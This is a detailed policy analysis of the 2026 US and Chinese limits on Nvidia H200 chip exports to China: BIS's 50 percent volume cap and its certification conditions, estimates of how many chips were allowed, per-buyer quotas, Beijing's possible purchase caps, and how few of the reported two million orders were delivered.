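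Nvidia could still have kept its promise by making customers elsewhere wait. Its statement covered only the United States, and CNAS points out that the rule does too. Companies headquartered outside the United States accounted for 38 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, so it had many other orders it could have delayed.

Nvidia also had a financial reason not to put China first. It said in August that it had been unable to pass any of the 25 percent tariff on to its Chinese customers. If customs officials valued each chip at its $27,000 sale price, Nvidia would pay a $6,750 tariff and keep about $20,000. That was still a good return on chips already in a warehouse, but the tariff made building new H200s for China a less attractive use of scarce memory and factory capacity.

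## How many chips would the US 50 percent cap have allowed?

CNAS estimates that the US volume cap would have let Nvidia send about 850,000 H200s to China. That is a little over 40 percent of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Other analysts put the limit between about 790,000 and one million. The exact number depends on how many H200s Nvidia has shipped for use in the United States, which the company does not publish.

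### What exporters had to certify

Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies that examine licence applications decide each one on its merits, instead of starting from a refusal. A chip qualifies for this review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is well under both limits, and AMD's faster MI325X is also under them. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not design a new one to fit, as it had done with the H20.

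The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule sets nine requirements in all. Five are the conditions on American supply, the volume cap, military use, customer screening and laboratory testing. The supply condition protects American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not just the H200, and the ban on military use extends to intelligence and weapons work. The exporter must also provide:

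- the number of these chips shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, along with the chip's specifications and an explanation of any changes to them since launch;
- a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- if the recipient rents out computing power, confirmation that it will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees, and will not let barred users run models trained on the chips;
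- a description of the recipient's physical security.

The exporter can submit the certifications after applying, as long as BIS receives them before the chips ship. Without them, the application goes back to the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The easier review covers only chips for use in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, gave Congress the example of a Chinese company building in Malaysia, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). (In November 2026 the United States also tightened its controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other people's overseas data centres, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported.)

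This restriction may have ruled out a good part of the demand. Most of the H200 licence requests were for use outside China, including one from Alibaba for data centres in Malaysia, according to sources in Hawkins and King's Bloomberg report, *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. The sources gave no chip numbers, and it is unclear whether the companies would have wanted as many H200s for use in China. But if the reported orders had a similar mix, many of the two million chips were for places where BIS would probably have refused them regardless of the cap.

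### The formula and the 850,000 estimate

For each model of chip, the cap is:

exports to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments for use in the United States

Under the cap, China can get at most one chip for every two that go to American users, or a third of the chips the two countries receive together. Sales to other countries do not affect the cap.

BIS wrote the formula in two slightly different ways. Its introduction to the rule compares shipments of the product, while the binding text compares total TPP. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes the cap in terms of TPP. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, tells exporters that either measure may apply. For the H200, the two measures give the same answer unless the count mixes faster and slower versions of the chip. If every chip has a TPP of 15,832, that number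 appears on both sides and cancels out.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia sold two million H200s worldwide and assumes that 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million, went to users in the United States. On those figures, the 50 percent cap would have allowed 850,000 chips.

The 85 percent comes from a survey of AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and all other countries except China had 11.5 percent. CNAS left China out to calculate the American share of the remaining market, which is about 87 percent. The survey covered many kinds of chip, so the result is only a rough guide to where the H200s went.

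Exporting two million H200s under the cap would have required four million US shipments, more than twice CNAS's estimate. Nvidia had sold roughly 4.3 million Hopper chips worldwide. Even if all of them had been H200s, an 85 percent US share would have produced a cap of only about 1.8 million.

### How far the estimate could be wrong

The table shows the cap for different combinations of worldwide sales and US share.

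| H200s sold worldwide | 75% to US users | 85% to US users | 100% to US users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 490,000 | 550,000 | 650,000 |
| 2 million | 750,000 | 850,000 | 1 million |
| 2.5 million | 940,000 | 1.06 million | 1.25 million |

If sales are two million chips, each ten-percentage-point change in the US share changes the cap by 100,000 chips. Every combination gives a cap far below two million.

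Published estimates mostly fall in the middle row. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) assumes sales of about 2.1 million and a US share of 75 percent, which gives 787,500. IFP says the limit could be as high as about one million, including AMD's chip, if sales or the US share were higher than it assumed. Its 75 percent is close to the US share of all AI computing, including China's. Nvidia could not legally sell the H200 in China, so CNAS's higher share is probably the better guess. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* gets about one million H200s by treating all two million as sales to the United States, which almost certainly overstates the US share.

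The lowest row is based on a different reading of the two million figure. In its estimate of how much memory has shipped with AI chips, Epoch AI treats two million as the number of H200s that Nvidia had made by early 2026. About 700,000 of these were still in stock, leaving 1.3 million shipped. With an 85 percent US share, the cap would be about 550,000, so Nvidia could not have sent all of its existing stock to China.

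However, Epoch AI's reasoning is partly circular. Bloomberg reported that shipments to China could reach one million chips, and Epoch AI doubled that figure because the cap is 50 percent. That would give two million chips shipped to American users, not two million made. Hawkins and King also describe the one million as an upper bound that Trump's team set early on, so officials may not have calculated it from sales. The low estimate therefore deserves less weight than the others.

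The other estimates all rely on Epoch AI's sales data, so an error in that data would skew them all in the same direction. CNAS and IFP both start from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hopper chips and assume that about half were H200s. The 900,000 figure in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes from CNAS's combined figure for the H200 and AMD's chip.

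The rule also covers the H100, and CNAS calculates that combined exports of all newly eligible chips could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. But each model has its own cap, so selling H100s would not have allowed Nvidia to export more H200s. CNAS also expected the government to approve only the two chips on which it could collect the 25 percent tariff.

### What happens as American buyers move on

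The cap is a lifetime total. The US side of the formula counts shipments from the chip's first commercial delivery in the United States to the date of the licence application. The rule gives no starting date for exports to China, so presumably they all count too. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million chips for 2026 alone, but a cap of 850,000 would have had to cover 2026 and every later year.

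The limit could still grow if Americans kept buying H200s. IAPS expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first and then level off. This looks much too high, since US customers would have to buy another 300,000 H200s every quarter. According to IFP, worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 together peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen to 23,000 by the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American users, the limit would have risen by fewer than 12,000. IAPS based its forecast on Nvidia's production in 2024, when the H200 was still new. CNAS and IFP both expected little further growth.

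In principle, Nvidia could have raised the limit by selling more H200s in the US, perhaps at a discount, since every two extra chips sold to American users would have allowed one more export. But raising it from 850,000 to two million would have required another 2.3 million American sales of a chip that most buyers were abandoning for Blackwell.

The same formula would allow many more exports of a newer chip. McGuire calculates that it could allow 2.5 million exports of the GB300, a Blackwell product, in 2027. The January rule excludes Blackwell's main chips because they are too fast, but he worries that it sets a precedent.

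The wording leaves at least two questions about how to count chips. Morgan Lewis reads the cap as a comparison with the chips that the exporter has shipped to American customers, but the binding text does not specify whose shipments count. If each exporter has its own limit, Nvidia and a server maker might both claim credit for the same H200, Nvidia when it sells the chip and the server maker when it sells the finished machine. The text also limits chips "exported" rather than chips licensed, so several applications could each pass the test but together exceed the cap, unless BIS keeps a running total of the licences it has granted.

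### The supply condition might have set a lower limit

If BIS had applied the supply condition strictly, Nvidia might never have reached the 50 percent cap.

For chips in stock, IFP found only weak public evidence that exports would leave American customers short. But it proposed a demanding test, under which an export takes chips away from Americans if even one American customer would buy them at the price offered to China. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 was below the $30,000 to $34,000 US online sellers were asking, but industry sources told IFP that some customers could pay as little as $17,000. BIS would need Nvidia's private order and price records to settle the matter.

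For new production, IFP found strong evidence of a conflict. Nvidia's H200 and B200 use the same memory, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. If the supply of that memory cannot grow, making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. IFP thought the roughly 250,000 H200s reportedly made for China by early March had probably already taken capacity from American customers.

On that analysis, a strict regulator would have let Nvidia sell the 700,000 chips reportedly in stock at the end of 2025 and refused licences for most of the chips it made later. McGuire goes further and argues that a faithful reading would block "most or all exports to China", while a loose one would address none of the concerns behind the controls. McGuire's first claim seems too strong for the chips already in stock.

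In a letter of 14 January, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), John Moolenaar, welcomed the supply condition but doubted that Nvidia could meet it for orders beyond its existing stock during the memory shortage. He asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 25 January.

### Could BIS check the certifications?

Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it chooses. The volume cap is probably one of the easier conditions to check, because export licences and customs records show how many chips went to China, and Nvidia has to report its US shipments. The main difficulty is tracing where chips sold through server makers ended up, since an American company's purchase for a data centre abroad generally does not count as US use.

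The supply condition is harder to check. IAPS points out that an American company whose order is late has a reason to complain to BIS, but a chip factory has no reason to reveal how it divides its capacity. BIS could ask TSMC and the memory makers, and IFP has drafted questions for BIS to use. McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove that a certification was knowingly false.

Critics had the least confidence in the conditions that apply after delivery. CNAS argues that a company such as Alibaba would not screen and report its cloud customers if doing so conflicted with Communist Party orders, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. It also cites Sophgo, which Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the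 ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

Two likely buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire notes that the list includes Tencent, and the Pentagon added Alibaba in June 2026, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). A listing does not automatically disqualify a buyer, because the BIS rule uses its own definition of a military user. Still, an exporter would have to certify that a listed company would keep the Chinese military from using its chips.

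IAPS also argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips arrive, because the chips have no remote "kill switch" and a company that has already bought hundreds of thousands may not care about losing access to more. The second reason depends on BIS approving very large sales. If it licensed smaller batches, a buyer that broke the rules would have more to lose.

BIS did add some safeguards. According to FDD, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that buyers had to accept inspections and that BIS had refused some orders, but he did not say whether any inspections had taken place. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared testimony for the same hearing, Kessler (2026) described the agency's enforcement resources as "spread too thin". BIS had 299 enforcement positions and 25 officials stationed abroad to police all controlled exports, and he asked for money to raise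 those numbers to 669 and 65. With its existing staff, BIS could probably have inspected a few large data centres, but monitoring who used the chips remotely would have been much harder.

### Why CNAS did not consider the cap a hard limit

CNAS calls the rule "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". The 50 percent figure is a condition for case-by-case review. An application that exceeds it is instead reviewed under the presumption of denial, which makes approval unlikely but does not forbid it. BIS can also change the percentage without asking for public comment, as it did when it issued the January rule, which took effect on the day of its official publication.

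Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill on 21 January that would let Congress review AI chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The committee's vote did not change the rule.

BIS could also approve far less than the cap, and the refusals Kessler described show that it used this power. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pushed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

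The administration presented the cap as evidence of restraint. Kratsios told the House Science Committee on 14 January that "we're not opening the floodgates", according to The Star. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip", said that China would not get Blackwell or Rubin, and argued that Chinese companies could not use H200s to compete with American cloud providers abroad. When a congressman raised military uses such as nuclear weapon design, he replied that China already had chips that could do this. Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

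Nvidia made a similar case to Trump, arguing that if Chinese companies keep using its chips, Huawei will earn less money and attract fewer developers. That favors selling a lot of chips, since companies that cannot get enough from Nvidia will have to buy from Huawei. The cap was a compromise between this argument and the reasons for selling few, which were to protect American supply and limit China's computing power. Hawkins and King report that officials worried about national security won an overall limit of one million H200s, which was more than many of them wanted but far below what Nvidia had first proposed. It is not clear whether officials chose the 50 percent formula to produce that number.

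### A limit for each buyer

In early March 2026, Hawkins and King reported that the administration was also discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company. AMD's comparable chips would count towards the same limit. The overall ceiling of one million would remain, but most applications came from a few large technology companies, which could receive "hundreds of thousands at most" in total. BIS declined to comment.

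At about $27,000 each, 75,000 H200s would cost $2 billion, around a seventh of what ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026. The limit was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they wanted, which fits the earlier report that each was ready to order more than 200,000.

The American allowance per company seems to have risen by August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes it as "understood to be up to 100,000 units". The table shows how many companies would have had to buy their full allowance to reach different totals.

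| Total H200s | Buyers needed at 75,000 each | Buyers needed at 100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 850,000 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 million | 14 | 10 |
| 2 million | 27 | 20 |

A limit for each buyer would have affected the reported orders more than the 50 percent cap did, because most of the orders came from a few companies. At a limit of 75,000 to 100,000 chips each, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could have bought 225,000 to 300,000 in total, or 11 to 15 percent of two million. Smaller companies could not easily have bought the rest, since few could spend $2 billion on chips.

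The Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers by July (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Ten companies with 100,000 chips each would reach exactly the one million ceiling, though this may be a coincidence. For all two million chips to go to China, the department would have had to waive the 50 percent cap and approve about twice as many buyers, each able to afford its full allowance.

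## What would a purchase cap set by Beijing have meant for the orders?

A Chinese cap would have reduced deliveries only if it was lower than both what Nvidia could supply and what Washington would allow. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock, and the US volume cap was around 850,000, so Beijing's cap would have had to be below roughly 700,000 to 850,000 chips to matter. The Chinese government never announced a number, but journalists later reported approvals well below that level, for more than 400,000 chips in January 2026 and fewer than 200,000 in July.

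### Beijing's moves in January 2026

In early December, the day after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were discussing ways to permit limited access to the H200, according to Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases* reported that the regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for demand forecasts a day later, while working out how to structure any limits. One proposal at those meetings was to make companies buy a certain number of domestic chips with each H200, according to LexisNexis.

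Five reports followed in the first half of January, all from unnamed sources:

- **7 January:** The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders that week. The aim was to stop them from stockpiling before the government decided on its terms, which would probably include compulsory purchases of domestic AI chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.
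- **8 January:** China planned to approve some imports for commercial use as soon as that quarter, according to Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*. It would bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies, but would review any requests from them case by case.
- **13 January:** Officials called in technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless "necessary". They did not define the word, according to The Decoder, which thought the vagueness was probably deliberate because it left room to loosen the policy later.
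- **14 January:** Reuters reported that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that H200s could not enter China. One source called the officials' wording so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted sources say*.
- **15 January:** Nikkei Asia reported that the central government was drafting rules on how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies could buy from foreign makers.

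These reports seem to conflict, since Bloomberg's sources expected approvals less than a week before customs officials began turning chips away. Beijing may have decided to let some H200s in but to block them all until it settled the terms. The Nikkei report fits this explanation, as does the approval in principle that three large companies received later in the month. Officials may instead have disagreed with each other or changed their minds. MLex's *China weighs blocking Nvidia H200 chip purchases on geopolitical tensions* (2026) reported on 13 January that the authorities were leaning towards blocking purchases because of recent US actions involving Venezuela's leadership.

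Reuters could not establish whether the instructions covered existing orders or only new ones. Even if existing orders were exempt, a company that had ordered chips in December still needed customs to let them in.

The exclusions Bloomberg described would probably have removed few of the two million chips, because most of the orders reportedly came from large private-sector internet companies. But companies such as Alibaba also provide cloud computing to state firms and government agencies, and Bloomberg's sources did not say whether Alibaba could use H200s for those customers.

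### What Nikkei Asia reported

China's draft rules would probably regulate the total volume of H200 chips that companies could buy, allowing some sales instead of banning them outright, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). Nikkei cited two people familiar with the matter but gave no number for the total volume. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia declined to comment.

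IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* reports that companies would have to justify their need for the chips, and that the authorities might decide which companies qualified and how many each could have. Officials were also considering a limit on the ratio of imported to domestic chips. The first approvals could come by the end of January, but the government had not settled on a policy.

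Beijing does not appear to have published a purchase cap. In July it was reportedly still deciding how many H200s to allow. In August each purchase still needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). On 6 November, Reuters' sources said that Beijing had yet to approve large-volume imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The government could still have had an unpublished cap, but no source has described one.

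### Why Beijing wanted some H200s but not two million

Officials gave companies no reasons for the January instructions, so accounts of Beijing's aims rely on anonymous sources, Chinese state media and outside analysts. These accounts mostly describe a conflict between two goals.

The first goal was computing capacity. Chinese companies could train models faster with H200s than with domestic chips, which were also in short supply. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, called Beijing's decision to let large companies buy H200s "a reality check for its AI chip ambitions" in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. MERICS thinks Beijing wanted the chips to go to a few companies that build large models, while smaller companies bought from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

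The second goal was to protect the market for those suppliers. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reviews arguments against the H200 in Chinese state media and policy commentary. Chinese chipmakers need customers to gain scale and experience, and every H200 sold could take a sale from them. Companies that buy Nvidia's chips also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which makes it expensive to switch to Huawei's equivalent later. Washington might also cut off the supply again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. Some commentators also warned that foreign chips might contain hidden means of surveillance or remote shutdown, which Nvidia has denied about the H20.

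A cap on volume is a natural compromise between these goals. If the first H200s go to the companies that need them most for training, each further chip adds less to China's AI research and is more likely to replace a domestic one. That is a reason to set the cap well above zero and well below what companies would buy without one, but it doesn't determine the exact number.

A third possible aim is bargaining with the United States, though the evidence for it is weaker. Reuters mentioned it in January only as one possibility. Chinese officials had asked companies how interested they were in Blackwell chips, which Washington was not allowing Nvidia to sell to China. The officials may have hoped to trade access to the Chinese market for better chips, but IBTimes UK presents the question as planning for future demand. If Beijing did want bargaining power, an unpublished limit would have helped,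 because it could loosen or tighten imports at short notice without changing a formal rule.

### Three ways to design a cap

Nikkei's description leaves room for at least three kinds of limit.

A **national total** limits how many foreign chips all Chinese companies together may buy. The government then has to divide that number among the companies, by its own judgement or by a rule such as first come, first served.

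A **quota per company** limits how many chips each buyer can purchase. The US government's limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese customer is an example. This design restricts large companies most, and any quota a small company does not use is lost unless the government lets companies trade it.

Under a **required ratio**, each company must buy a certain number of domestic chips for every H200, so it can import more H200s if it also buys more from Chinese suppliers.

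Beijing could have combined these caps. In January, officials were reportedly considering both a limit on total volume and a ratio, and IBTimes UK described authorities deciding how many chips each company could have, which is close to a quota.

### The lowest limit decides

Four quantities limited how many H200s could reach China, and deliveries could not exceed the smallest of them:

deliveries ≤ min(orders, supply, US volume cap, Beijing cap)

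Chinese buyers reportedly ordered two million chips. The supply was the 700,000 in stock, if that figure is right, plus any more that Nvidia chose to make. The table shows what four possible national totals would have allowed, using the central estimate of 850,000 for the US volume cap. The third column assumes that Nvidia made at least 150,000 more chips, enough to reach the US cap.

| Beijing cap | Maximum deliveries from stock alone | Maximum deliveries with new production | Share of 2 million filled | What limits deliveries |
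|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 10% | Beijing cap |
| 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 20% | Beijing cap |
| 850,000 | 700,000 | 850,000 | 35% to 42.5% | Stock, or both governments' caps equally |
| 1.5 million | 700,000 | 850,000 | 35% to 42.5% | Stock, or the US volume cap |

Raising Beijing's cap from 200,000 to 400,000 chips would double the number that could arrive, but raising it from 850,000 to 1.5 million would add none. In every row of the table, Chinese companies receive less than half of the chips they reportedly ordered, so most of the two million could not have arrived even without a cap from Beijing.

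The results for Beijing caps of 200,000 and 400,000 chips do not depend much on the estimates. A cap of 400,000 would still have been the lowest limit if Nvidia's stock had been 40 percent smaller than reported, or if the US cap had been half the central estimate. The result for a Beijing cap of 850,000 is more sensitive to the estimates. If the US cap was one million, as some analysts thought, and Nvidia made enough chips, Beijing's cap would have reduced deliveries by 150,000.

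With a Beijing cap below 700,000, Nvidia would also not have needed to make more H200s for China. Its reported transfer of TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin in March would have made sense if the company expected Beijing to admit only a few hundred thousand.

Nikkei did not say whether Beijing's limit would apply for one year or permanently, whereas the US cap is a lifetime total. If Beijing had allowed 400,000 chips a year, companies would have reached the US cap of 850,000 early in the third year. Beijing's limit would have held deliveries back until then, and the US cap would have done so afterwards.

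### Limits on each company can cut the total further

The formula gives a maximum, and limits on individual companies can bring deliveries well below it. Suppose Beijing had given ten companies a quota of 100,000 H200s each, or a million in total. If the three largest wanted at least 200,000 each and the other seven wanted 30,000 each, the three largest would receive 300,000 in total and the other seven 210,000. Only 510,000 chips would arrive, although neither government's national limit had been reached.

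According to reports in late January, Beijing had cleared three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, an average of at least 133,000 each. The American limit per company, whether 75,000 or 100,000, would have kept them well below that.

### How a ratio would have worked

With a required ratio, the number of H200s a company can buy depends on how many domestic chips it can get:

H200s ≤ domestic chips ÷ domestic chips required per H200

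Alibaba and ByteDance were each said to want at least about 200,000 H200s. If a company wanting 200,000 could obtain 100,000 domestic chips, a rule requiring one domestic chip for every H200 would limit it to 100,000 H200s, half of what it wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* mentioned that ratio as a possibility. A rule requiring one domestic chip for every two H200s would let the company buy all 200,000, while a rule requiring two domestic chips for every H200 would limit it to 50,000.

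The result also depends on whether officials compare numbers of chips or computing power. By IFP's comparison, an H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so at a one-to-one ratio of computing power, 100,000 Ascends would entitle the company to about 76,000 H200s. Nori Chiou of White Oak Capital Partners, an investment firm, told Reuters in December that the H200 had two to three times the computing performance of the best domestic chips. By his estimate, the same number of Ascends would entitle the company to only 33,000 to 50,000 H200s.

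Officials would also have to decide whether domestic chips that a company was going to buy anyway count towards the ratio. If they do, a company that already buys a lot from Huawei could import H200s at little extra cost. If only additional purchases count, the rule works like a surcharge. Suppose a domestic chip costs $15,000 but is worth only $10,000 to the buyer (both figures are invented). If the company has to buy one domestic chip for every H200, it loses $5,000 each time, which raises the effective price of an H200 from $27,000 to $32,000. The surcharge could be close to zero for a company that has plenty of inference work for the domestic chips and keeps its H200s for training.

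A one-to-one ratio would have required companies to buy two million domestic chips to import all the H200s they had reportedly ordered. Chiou said that Chinese demand for AI computing already exceeded what local chipmakers could produce, so companies would have had trouble finding anywhere near that many. A strict ratio would therefore have kept out the most H200s when domestic chips were scarcest and Chinese AI companies most needed imports. That may be why officials kept discussing a ratio without settling on one. On 23 January, Bloomberg Tax reported that Beijing would encourage companies to buy some domestic chips as a condition of approval, but had not set an exact number.

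### The approvals of late January

On 28 January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Its four sources said other companies were joining a queue for later approvals, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. Two days later, Reuters reported that the AI company DeepSeek had also received approval. The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies' purchases, but the NDRC was still deciding the conditions, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

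If the figure of 400,000 chips is accurate, it would have covered a fifth of the reported orders. That was probably fewer than the three companies wanted, since Alibaba and ByteDance alone had reportedly told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000 each. At $27,000 each, the chips would still have brought Nvidia $10.8 billion.

However, the approvals did not yet allow buyers to import the chips. A fifth source told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive and that customers with approvals were not placing orders. Jensen Huang said on 29 January that Nvidia had not heard of any approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. Both statements are consistent with the four sources' account if Beijing had agreed to a quantity but left the terms open. In that case, buyers could not have judged whether the chips were worth ordering.

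The US licences were not settled either. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that Washington was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions, including customer checks meant to keep the chips from China's military. With both obstacles in place in early February, it is hard to say how many chips would have shipped if Beijing's terms had been looser.

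The 400,000 figure did not work as a cap because it was a total for named buyers, with more companies expected to follow, and because other obstacles kept purchases near zero. In May, Reuters reported that Chinese companies with US licences had pulled back from buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The guidance followed a change on the American side that Reuters' sources did not explain. Chinese officials were also reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States.

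### The smaller plan of July

On 8 July, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s to relieve a shortage of AI chips. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might soon receive permission. The total was undecided but could be fewer than 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested earlier in the year, according to Sophia, in *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*. A source separately told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to allow limited purchases (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). This supports the report of a plan, but the figure comes only from The Information's sources.

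The conditions were more specific than in January:

- Companies had to say how many chips they needed and why they could not use domestic ones.
- They could use the H200s only to train models, and were to use Chinese processors for inference.
- They could process only public data on them, and no sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026).

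These conditions would have lowered demand as well as supply. A company that had planned to use half its H200s for inference, for example, would have had little reason to ask for that half. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, described the plan as a cap that would leave the inference market to domestic chipmakers and keep Nvidia from crowding out their work on training chips. It said it would not consider the plan settled until the chips had been paid for and delivered.

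The July report also suggests that the companies asked Chinese regulators for far fewer chips than the total Reuters' sources had described in December. If 200,000 was less than half of what the companies had requested, they had asked for more than 400,000. That is only a minimum, but a source who knew of requests for two million would more naturally have said "a tenth". However, the companies may have asked Beijing for only what they thought it would grant, and the comparison may leave out smaller buyers.

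By then Beijing's reported limit was much tighter than Washington's. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026), the United States had licensed around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. Three of those companies buying their full allowance would exceed a Chinese limit of 200,000.

The NDRC decided on each purchase separately rather than granting companies even that amount as an allowance. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 chips. Chinese regulators effectively capped imports by keeping them far below what the United States had licensed. But the cap was the sum of the separate approvals, and no buyer could know that total in advance.

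Beijing's limit also applied mainly to where the chips went. According to Goel, regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there. James reported that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. A company could therefore buy more H200s than Beijing would let into the mainland, although Hong Kong had too little power and data-centre space to run large numbers of them. The rule Nikkei described would have limited purchases wherever the chips went.

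### Would a cap have opened the market or closed it?

The effect of a cap depends on what would have happened without one. Compared with free imports, a cap of 200,000 chips would have kept out at least 500,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock and could probably have exported under the US volume cap. Compared with the customs instruction of mid-January, which let in no chips, it would have allowed 200,000 into China.

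The second comparison is more realistic, because Beijing had stopped purchases of the H20 the year before and never seems to have considered allowing unlimited H200 purchases. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed" into China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). At that point, a published limit of even 200,000 chips would have been good news for Nvidia, worth about $5.4 billion in sales if buyers used all of it.

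A published cap would also have helped companies plan. ByteDance could have signed a firm order for its share and built a data centre around it, and Nvidia could have decided how many H200s to set aside for China. Under case-by-case approval, both had to guess how many chips Beijing would allow. But a fixed cap would have reduced Beijing's control, since companies would have expected their full share even if domestic chips improved or relations with Washington got worse.

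## What happened to the orders during 2026?

Chinese companies received only a small part of what they had reportedly ordered. Nvidia had substantial sales in only one quarter, the three months to 25 October 2026, when licensed Hopper products brought in $2.4 billion from China. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, or 4 percent of two million. Reuters' sources said in early November that another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping.

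### Licences without deliveries, February to July

Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers by 24 February. By May, the US government had reportedly cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each.

Official licensing figures came out only on 19 November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). They cover December 2025 to May 2026, when BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals allowed Tencent and its subsidiaries 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, the search company Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

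Tencent's 150,000 chips are twice the per-company limit that Reuters had reported. BIS may have counted a subsidiary as a separate buyer, or the limit may have been looser than Reuters' sources believed.

The total includes both Nvidia and AMD chips. Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, puts the number of H200s at 579,868. Mark writes for a small investment blog, so the figure may be unreliable, but subtracting it from the total leaves exactly 300,000 chips for AMD, which looks like a real split rather than a guess. However, CNAS's estimates imply that the US volume cap would have allowed only about 50,000 AMD chips. If BIS enforced that limit, about 830,000 of the approved chips were H200s, just under the 850,000 that CNAS estimated the cap allowed. Under either estimate, BIS had by May licensed less than half of the two million H200s ordered.

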